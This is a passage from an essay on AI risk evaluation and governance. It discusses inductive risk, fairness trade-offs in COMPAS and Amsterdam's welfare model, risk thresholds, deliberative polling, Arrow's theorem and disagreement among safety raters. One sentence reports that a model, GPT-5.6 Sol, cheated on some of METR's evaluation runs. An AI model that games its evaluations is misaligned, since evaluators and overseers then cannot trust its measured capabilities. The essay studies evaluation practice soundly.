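Developers could start a slower test now. A company that follows STREAM in reporting internal dissent could also have the majority and the dissenters write down dated predictions, such as whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak within three months. After a few dozen releases, outsiders could compare how often each side was right and check whether the company acted on the warnings that came true.

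## Why some disputes survive agreement on the facts

The two assessors who applied the release rule in the first section disagreed only about whether a 3 percent chance of disaster is worth taking. Dated predictions can't settle that disagreement, though they can show which of two assessors is better at judging probabilities.

One possible solution would be for the evaluator to report the facts, including how probable the harm is, and for somebody else to supply the values. This would suit evaluators because it would keep them out of politics. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether facts and values can be separated in this way.

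### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. That judgement is ethical because how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

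In Rudner's factory examples, an inspector who certifies that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand much better evidence than one who certifies a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. In statistics, a researcher similarly has to choose a significance level, such as 5 percent or 1 percent, before rejecting a hypothesis. That level sets how often she will raise a false alarm when there is nothing to find, and she can't determine mathematically what rate is acceptable. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

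The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner's argument is stronger than the common complaint that scientists are biased, because it applies even to a scientist with no biases. He granted that critics could dismiss personal bias as bad science, and the choice of what to study as something that happens before the science starts.

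An AI evaluator can't directly test the claim that a model is unable to help an amateur build a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that evaluators rely on proxies, such as whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. The evaluator has to decide how many such tests are enough to support the claim. She would need far fewer to claim that the model can't write a decent sonnet, because a mistake about that would do much less harm.

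### Reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses, and leave decisions to the people who act on those probabilities.

He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch is safe may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will then give one of them the wrong advice. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

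Jeffrey's point applies well to AI. A developer might offer the same model to a few vetted hospitals, sell it to the public, or publish its weights, after which anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. One verdict of "safe" can't be right for all three, but a probability of harm for each use would let decision-makers apply their own limits on risk.

Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires values. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, sides with Rudner. An estimate of uncertainty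 can itself be wrong, so someone has to judge whether it is reliable enough. In her view, reporting uncertainty moves the value judgement into that assessment, where it is harder to see.

Rudner and Douglas are right that an evaluator still makes a value judgement when she reports a probability, but that judgement usually matters much less than it would in a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose she can't tell whether her evidence supports a risk of 2 or 3 percent, and chooses 3 because she is worried about the harm. Only a decision-maker whose limit for acceptable risk lies between 2 and 3 percent will act differently. A cautious assessor with a limit of 1 percent would refuse either way, and a tolerant one with a limit of 10 percent would approve either way. If the evaluator had reported "unsafe" instead, she would have made the tolerant assessor's decision using her own limit rather than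 his.

This defence of Jeffrey works only if the range is narrow. If it runs from 0.5 to 15 percent, as in the first section, the evaluator's choice of figure could decide the question for both assessors. She could report the whole range, which is almost certainly correct but doesn't tell either of them what to do. A narrower range would be more useful but more likely to be wrong. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and choosing the width of this range seems to be one of them.

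### Judgements inside a study

Rudner and Jeffrey argued about the conclusions that researchers draw. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to the choices researchers make earlier in a study. Its main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined the females' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

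Pathologists classified the same liver slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and reached different counts each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree even with new standards meant to clarify the categories. They settled cases by majority vote, and a published account called four votes out of seven a consensus.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous, and industry may have to pay for unnecessary rules. Maine relaxed its regulations after the 1990 count. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep concern about these consequences from influencing the diagnoses, but it couldn't here because the higher doses caused other liver damage that the pathologists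 could see on the slides.

The toxicologists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, but there were only about 50 of them. If the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group that size would contain no extra cases about 60 percent of the time, so the result was compatible with both views. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't.

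AI evaluators make similar choices. METR had to decide how to count the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and the annotators in the institutes' joint tests had to decide whether an agent has failed if it starts a malicious task and then stops. Someone who reads only the final score can't see these decisions, and by then the evaluators have already made value judgments that Jeffrey advised leaving to the reader.

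The best defence of Jeffrey's view is that researchers can publish the results under each reasonable choice, as METR did with its three time horizons. A regulator could likewise have looked at all three tumour counts. This works when there are only a few disputed choices and the researchers know the effect of each, which they often don't. Douglas points out that epidemiologists use death certificates to identify causes of death, although nobody knows exactly how often the certificates are wrong about rare diseases.

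Douglas thinks values can help determine how much evidence to demand, but only when there is real uncertainty and a mistake would have foreseeable consequences. In her view, values can't replace evidence, because wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. An evaluator who is very worried about biological weapons can therefore insist on more tests, but she must not mark a harmless answer as harmful.

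### How hard to try, and when to stop

"Elicitation" means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools or more computing time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failed test may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability, or only that the evaluator didn't elicit it.

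Rudner would say that the evaluator must decide when repeated failure is good enough evidence of inability, and that the answer depends on what could happen if she is wrong. Jeffrey would tell her to report the result for each level of effort and let readers decide. AISI did roughly this when it showed how performance on hacking tasks rose with the number of tokens. But its figures stop at the largest number of tokens it tried. If a state's hackers could use a hundred times as many, somebody has to estimate how much better the model would do in that worst case, for which there is the least evidence.

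Deciding when to stop testing is partly a calculation. Suppose another week of tests has a 2 percent chance of revealing a danger the evaluator would otherwise miss, and that finding it would prevent a harm of size *H*. If the week's delay does harm of size *D*, the extra tests are worthwhile when 0.02 × *H* is greater than *D*, that is, when *H* is more than 50 times *D*. An evaluator who thinks the harm prevented would be 20 times as bad as the delay will stop now, and a colleague who thinks it would be 200 times as bad will continue, even though both accept the 2 percent figure.

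Jeffrey could treat the choice of further tests as a decision about what to study, and Rudner's argument didn't rely on decisions of that kind. That is fair as long as the evaluator who stops early reports the 2 percent chance that she has missed something. If she writes only that she found no dangerous capability, readers will probably assume that she looked as hard as they would have wanted.

Developers face a related choice when they set a safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that nobody can run evaluations constantly. Developers therefore choose tests that should give a warning some months, or some amount of computing power, before a model reaches the dangerous level. A wide buffer causes more false alarms, and a narrow one raises the chance that a model crosses the line unnoticed. Better data can show how often each would happen, but developers must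 still judge how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed warning.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while designing a test instead of debating them during the test. This still requires a value judgement, but evaluators make it earlier and other people can see it.

### What to call "very low"

Risk reports often end with a phrase instead of a number, as when Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research "very low". Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An adviser limited to a short list of phrases must often pick one that is a little too strong or a little too weak, and her choice may depend on which mistake would be worse.

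The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale that gives fixed meanings to phrases about probability. "Very unlikely", for instance, means a probability of at most 10 percent. Many people would call a 9 percent chance of rain "very low", but few would say that of a 9 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. In a risk report, "very low" therefore seems to express how bad the outcome would be as well as how probable it is.

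Some defenders of value-free science cite the IPCC as proof that advisers can report their uncertainty without making value judgements. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its findings into claims policymakers can use. Even so, a published scale for uncertainty is clearly better than an undefined "very low", because a reader who disagrees with the scale can at least find out what it is.

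Other words in AI safety policies rest on similar unstated judgements. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to look for any "substantial" increase in risk, which it defines as greater than detectable. But larger studies can detect smaller increases. Suppose that 20 percent of novices complete a dangerous task without AI. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial with 50 people in each group would reliably detect an increase only if AI raised the success rate to about 45 percent. A trial with 5,000 people in each group would detect a rise to a little over 22 percent. Under this definition, an evaluator could make the same effect count as "substantial" by recruiting more people.

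The same recommendations warn about judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. If the baseline is always the previous model, developers can gradually come to accept much more dangerous ones. Ten successive models that each add 10 percent to the existing risk would multiply it by about 2.6. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that organisations use marginal risk inconsistently. It also notes that developers mostly express the risk they will accept as a capability threshold, not as a probability and severity of harm. Whoever set the threshold had already decided how much risk was acceptable, so a finding that a model is "below the threshold" is not purely a measurement.

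### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a clear example of one that survives agreement on the data. US courts use such scores to help decide who can be released and on what bond. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted defendants as higher risk ("flagged") if their score was medium or high, and as reoffenders if police arrested them again within that period.

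| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders whom COMPAS didn't flag | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to flag a black defendant as a white one. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, emphasised the predictive value, which is similar for the two groups. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* said that ProPublica's statistics didn't account for the different base rates and that its conclusion of racial bias was false.

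Both patterns can occur together because of an identity associated with *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which studied the same data. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of people the tool wrongly flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

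Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group reoffend, and a fifth of the second. In both groups, 60 percent of the people the tool flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40 percent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those are 60 percent of its flags, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second group, it correctly flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800 people, or 10 percent. The tool has the same PPV and FNR in both groups, but someone who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first.

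Nobody can remove this difference by programming the tool more carefully. If the base rates differ and the tool is imperfect, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ. A court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 320 harmless people in the second group instead of 80, but that would hardly be an improvement. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) distinguishes at least six kinds of fairness and shows that, except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy all of them.

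ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about the numbers. A judge may want a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours equal predictive value. A defendant who doesn't go on to reoffend may care more that such defendants are wrongly flagged at the same rate whatever their race, which favours equal false positive rates. More data on the same defendants wouldn't show which of these two measures matters more.

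Suppose that one in a thousand users of an AI model is planning an attack, and that a misuse detector catches 90 percent of these users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. About 11 out of 12 people it flags will be innocent. A developer and an outside evaluator could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to suspend the flagged accounts.

### What remained factual about COMPAS

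Some of the COMPAS dispute was still about facts, including the base rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had selected its two-year sample. Among the people it hadn't been able to follow for two years, ProPublica dropped those who hadn't reoffended but kept some who had. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from the correct figure of 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent.

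The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. The predictive values changed more. If the error rates stay exactly the same, correcting the base rate lowers the overall positive predictive value from 61 to about 52 percent. A flag was therefore weaker evidence of future crime than either side's use of the original data suggested.

A harder factual question is whether new arrests are a good measure of new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest black people than white people who do the same things, the true base rates may be closer together than those in the table. If they were equal, the identity would no longer require the false positive rates to differ, and Northpointe would lose its main explanation for the gap. ProPublica also found that, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, black defendants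 were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Whether that calculation left out something important is also a factual question.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector led to a similar dispute, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described in a joint investigation in June 2025. The city had developed a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that staff should investigate for possible mistakes or fraud. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system.

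Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the training data to reduce this gap. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's own staff, and the city abandoned it that November.

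The officials behind the project hoped Smart Check would make investigations fairer and more efficient. The pilot was decisive for them, and a better result would presumably have led the city to continue. Two critics objected without waiting for the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the city's AI systems as an informal adviser, thought that using such a model on real people had fundamental problems that nobody could fix. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, also opposed the project.

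The pilot ended the project without settling the disagreement. If the city builds a model with no measurable bias, officials may want to use it, and people who object to ranking welfare applicants by suspicion will still object.

### A test for telling value disputes from factual ones

Amsterdam's experience suggests a way to find out what kind of dispute two assessors are having. Each assessor can first say what evidence would change their verdict. Both can then assume the same probability of harm and see whether they still disagree. Finally, they can keep that probability fixed and vary their assumptions about how serious each mistake would be until one of them changes their verdict.

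The table applies this test to three invented disputes between a developer who wants to release a model and an evaluator who objects. Each person has an estimate of the risk and a limit above which they would oppose release.

| Developer's estimate and limit | Evaluator's estimate and limit | If both assume the developer's estimate | If both assume the evaluator's estimate | If both assume 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
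| 0.5%, limit 5% | 8%, limit 5% | Both release | Both refuse | Both release |
| 2%, limit 10% | 6%, limit 1% | They disagree | They disagree | They disagree |
| 0.5%, limit 10% | 20%, limit 1% | Both release | Both refuse | They disagree |

The dispute in the top row is factual, because the two assessors would agree whichever probability they shared. The dispute in the middle row is about values. Swapping estimates makes the bottom row look like the top row, but the two assessors would disagree about any risk between 1 and 10 percent. If research moved both of their estimates into that range, they would agree on the facts but still disagree about the release. It is therefore worth trying several probabilities, not only the two that the assessors started with.

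The answers also suggest that the developer and the evaluator in the top row should spend their time on tests. In the middle row, they should stop arguing about the estimate, and someone has to use a different kind of procedure to decide whose limit applies.

The test depends on honest answers, which people may have reasons not to give. A developer that doesn't want a delay can present its preference as a technical objection, and an evaluator who would oppose the release at any level of risk can keep asking for more evidence. Writing the answers down beforehand helps, as it does in adversarial collaboration. If an assessor gets the result she asked for and immediately asks for a different one, the dispute probably wasn't about the evidence.

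Factual disagreements can also look like disagreements about values. The release rule weighs consequences that depend partly on predictions, such as how many people an attack would kill or how many patients a new model would help. Two assessors with very different limits may care equally about human life but expect different numbers of deaths. Before concluding that their values differ, someone should ask them to assume the same consequences as well as the same probability.

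The inductive risk argument raises a deeper problem for the test, which asks people to hold the probability fixed. If Douglas is right, the evaluator's values may already have influenced that probability through how she graded doubtful answers and when she stopped testing. Someone would have to check those choices separately, for example by having a person with the opposite worry grade the same transcripts.

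Some people also won't answer in terms of costs. A welfare recipient who thinks the city has no right to score her will object however accurate the model is. Varying the costs will show that her verdict never changes, but it won't show whether she is right. Because the test starts from a dispute, nobody is likely to use it on spurious unanimity, where assessors approve the same release for incompatible reasons.

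## Who should settle disagreements about values

When two assessors agree on the probability of harm but disagree about release, somebody has to choose whose risk limit applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* puts the choice of limits before the risk assessment. The main candidates to make that choice are experts, elected governments and their regulators, the people exposed to the risk, and the developer.

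### Four candidates

Experts are good at comparing one risk with another, and governments that don't make these comparisons can lose lives they could have saved. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared about 500 life-saving measures in the US. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life they saved. In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the judge Stephen Breyer proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants set priorities across agencies, so that the same money would protect more people.

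Experts in other industries have also worked out limits that AI evaluators could borrow. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. But such limits count only deaths, and people care about more than that, including whether they chose the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, that are about 1,000 times as great as the risks it accepts from others. An expert who calls this difference irrational is making a value judgement about consent, which her expertise does not qualify her to make.

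Elected governments have a better claim to settle these disagreements because voters can remove them and because they can hold every developer to the same limit, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds, meaning limits on the probability and severity of harm. Because current estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

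Governments have been slow to settle disagreements about values. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to determine thresholds for intolerable risk. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in France. The French summit, in February 2025, produced none. Governments also answer only to their own voters, but a model released in California can harm people in Kenya.

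People exposed to a risk can argue that nobody else is entitled to accept it for them. Asking for their consent works well when the group is small. A hospital can ask its patients whether they want a chatbot to help with diagnosis, and those who refuse can see a doctor instead. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic exposes everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would block the release. Without vetoes, asking everyone for consent would just mean holding a vote.

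The developer knows the most about its model and can act fastest. If it must also pay for any harm, it has a reason to be careful. Suppose withholding a safe model would cost $1 billion and releasing an unsafe one would do $1 trillion of damage. Under the release rule from the first section, a developer that had to pay for all the damage would refuse to release the model if the probability of danger were above about 0.1 percent. But a developer with only $50 billion can't lose more than that, so it would accept a probability of up to about 2 percent. To make developers take such risks into account, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance and extra damages in smaller cases that could have become disasters. These would help, but no insurer could cover the worst cases.

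Who should set the limit on acceptable risk depends on who would be hurt and whether anyone could compensate them. A developer that could pay for any harm its model causes can reasonably set its own limit and take responsibility for the results. When the harm would be too large for any company to pay for, a government should set the limit after hearing from experts on the size of the risks and from the people exposed to them.

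### What the EU Code of Practice asks developers to justify

The EU currently lets developers choose the limit and asks them to explain it. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act that is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. For each risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must then describe and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

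The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for possibilities such as testers failing to bring out the model's full ability or users getting round its safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail why it judged them acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how it made the decision.

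CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is useful, but it doesn't settle the value dispute, because the chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk. A developer with a 1 percent limit and another with a 10 percent limit could both write a careful justification.

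The public has a small part in settling disagreements about values. A developer must state whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions, but it can truthfully answer no. The chapter also lists interviews with lay people and community consultations as ways to gather information about a risk. Participants can tell the developer how a model affects them, but they have no say in whether the effects are acceptable.

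A company's wording can also determine whether a model counts as critical. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework that places a model at the critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the company's threat scenarios. Below that level, the company itself weighs the risks against the benefits. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same attack, a second model would arguably not enable it uniquely, however dangerous it was. Because the company has had to put the word "uniquely" in writing, a regulator could object to it.

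### Analysis and deliberation

In 1996 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Understanding Risk*, an influential proposal for bringing the public into such decisions. It describes two activities, analysis and deliberation, that should inform each other throughout. Analysis uses systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, scientists, and people interested in or affected by the decision discuss the issue together.

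These people help decide from the start what the problem is, which options to consider and which harms to study. Analysts then do the research, and the participants examine the results and may ask for more. At the end, a written synthesis sets out what everyone has learned and what remains in dispute. The Council gave five tests of success: getting the science right, getting the right science, getting the right participation, getting the participation right, and producing an accurate and balanced synthesis.

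"Getting the right science" means studying the questions that matter to the people affected, and AI evaluators could learn most from this criterion. For example, the California and New York laws omit emotional dependence on chatbots, but parents on a panel would probably have raised it before anyone designed a test.

A negotiation over drinking water shows how the process can work. Chlorine kills dangerous microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. In 1992 and 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency brought together water companies, health officials, environmental groups and others to negotiate new rules. They agreed on a first set of limits, a large programme to collect data, and a second round of rule-making after the data had been collected. The participants didn't have to settle how many infections were worth risking to prevent one cancer, because they could agree on a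 cautious first step and on what they needed to know next.

In 2008 the Council reviewed the evidence on public participation in environmental decisions and concluded that it improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when agencies do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly. Even when participation is well organised, somebody has to choose who counts as affected, and the government agency still makes the final decision. The process is also far too slow to run for each new model, so AI regulators would have to use it to set limits that apply to many models and leave evaluators to test each model against them.

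### Asking a random sample of the public

Organisers of citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls select members of the public, usually at random within quotas for characteristics such as age and sex, whereas interest groups send people who already have strong views. The participants hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question in small groups, and vote or answer a questionnaire.

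Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) held two such juries in the UK, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. For two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they favoured accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations at least as important. An expert couldn't have worked out these preferences from the systems' test scores. The jurors' answers also suggest that one rule for every use of AI would suit the public badly.

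A jury of 18 is too small to measure public opinion, though. If the public were evenly divided, chance alone would produce a split of 12 to 6 or wider about 24 percent of the time. Deliberative polls use larger samples. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. Participants answered the same questions before and after their discussions. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. But Meta sponsored the poll and asked how chatbots should behave, which is an easier subject for a company than whether to release a model at all.

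A 2017 South Korean poll better shows how opinions change when the stakes are high. The government had stopped work on two partly built nuclear reactors and promised to follow the advice of a panel of citizens. Of the 471 who completed the process, 36.6 percent at first wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6 percent wanted to abandon them, and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and a final weekend of discussion, 59.5 percent chose to finish them and 40.5 percent to abandon them. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

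The discussions produced a decision that the government carried out, but they didn't bring the two sides together, since both gained supporters from the undecided. A similar panel could choose between a 1 percent and a 10 percent limit for a type of AI risk. It would need evaluators to explain what those figures mean, and an organiser with no stake in the answer, because whoever writes the briefing material can influence the vote.

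### Agreeing on the action and not the reasons

People can sometimes reach a decision without settling their differences about values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such "incompletely theorised agreements" in 1995. For example, judges may agree that a defendant should win, or on a fairly narrow rule, without agreeing on a theory of justice. Sunstein thinks this lets people with deep moral differences live together and show each other respect, because nobody has to give up their basic beliefs.

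Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about human extinction could both support a law that protects employees who report dangerous practices at AI companies. One may care about fairness to job applicants and the other about future generations. If they had to agree on what matters most before acting, the law would never pass.

This resembles the spurious unanimity that Mongin criticised, in which people support the same bridge because they expect opposite things from it. But if both supporters of the law expect it to bring hidden problems to light, they agree about its effects, and their different values do no harm. Suppose instead that two people support a licence for AI developers, one because she expects it to slow the largest companies and the other because he expects it to protect them from competitors. At least one will be disappointed, and the agreement will probably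 break down. Each side should therefore say what it expects a measure to do before relying on an agreement.

Sunstein accepts that such agreements can be wrong, and that people sometimes need a deeper theory to see that a settled practice is unjust. The agreements also give little guidance in new cases. Two assessors who agree, for different reasons, to withhold one model may not know how to judge the next one.

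### Voting and Arrow's theorem

When people can't agree on an action, they can vote. Suppose a panel can release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or withhold it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everyone | Vetted customers | Withhold |
| Ben | Vetted customers | Withhold | Everyone |
| Chloe | Withhold | Everyone | Vetted customers |

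Chloe's ranking makes sense if she thinks that giving a powerful model only to vetted customers is worse than giving it to everyone. By two votes to one, the panel prefers release to everyone over release to vetted customers, release to vetted customers over withholding, and withholding over release to everyone, so every option loses to another. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, she can get any result she wants by choosing which two go first.

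The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a different voting rule won't solve the general problem. Suppose that there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, and that each voter ranks all the options, with ties allowed. Arrow's theorem states that no rule for turning the voters' rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

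- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

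A group's ranking is transitive if, whenever the group ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z. Majority voting between pairs of options meets the four conditions, but the ranking it produces in the example is not transitive.

The theorem shows that no voting rule can guarantee a good result for every set of rankings, but voting can still work well for some sets. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side. Suppose that five people's preferred limits on risk are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 percent. The median, 1 percent, would beat any other limit in a head-to-head vote. The person who wants 10 percent would gain nothing by exaggerating, because a higher figure would leave the median unchanged, as it would with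 a panel's estimates. A panel should therefore vote on a limit where it can, and avoid voting on a list of unrelated options.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings. If people instead score each option from 0 to 100, the group can consider how strongly they feel. But somebody then has to decide whether one person's 80 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate their scores.

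In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried a form of voting on values. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic trained a model on the rules that had support across different groups of voters. It left out statements that divided the groups, such as whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. The method is good at finding common ground, but the company still has to decide the questions people disagree on.

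### Bargaining and the default

The two sides can also bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose a developer and a public body are dividing benefits worth 100 from a staged release. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 50. If the developer could release the model without a deal and get 60, while the public got nothing, the developer gets 80 and the public 20.

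The public's bargaining position is weaker when the developer can act alone, even though the public is no less deserving. Bargaining over values is therefore fair only if the starting point is fair, and a rule that nobody may release a model without a deal would change the outcome more than skilful negotiation would.

### Who decides which outputs are harmful

People disagree about values in everyday safety work too. Developers pay raters to label a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe, and use the labels to train and test models. Usually only three to five people rate each conversation, and the majority's label becomes the official one.

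For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings to find out what this practice misses. They recruited 123 people in the US from different age and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings for each conversation.

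*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 among these raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It also finds that the raters' demographic groups only weakly predicted their ratings.

Later studies with other data also suggest that raters' traits explain little of the variation in their ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Raters' traits, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, or 7 percent when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained about 27 percent. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo,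 2026) looked at eight datasets and measured only the differences between raters. On average, age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 5 percent of these differences, and raters' cultural region also explained about 5 percent.

A developer therefore can't learn much about a person's view of safety from their age or ethnicity, and asking people what they value works better than filling demographic quotas. But groups that differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by how traditional or secular their people are and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items were judged unsafe by exactly one group, so a developer that left that group out would label those items safe.

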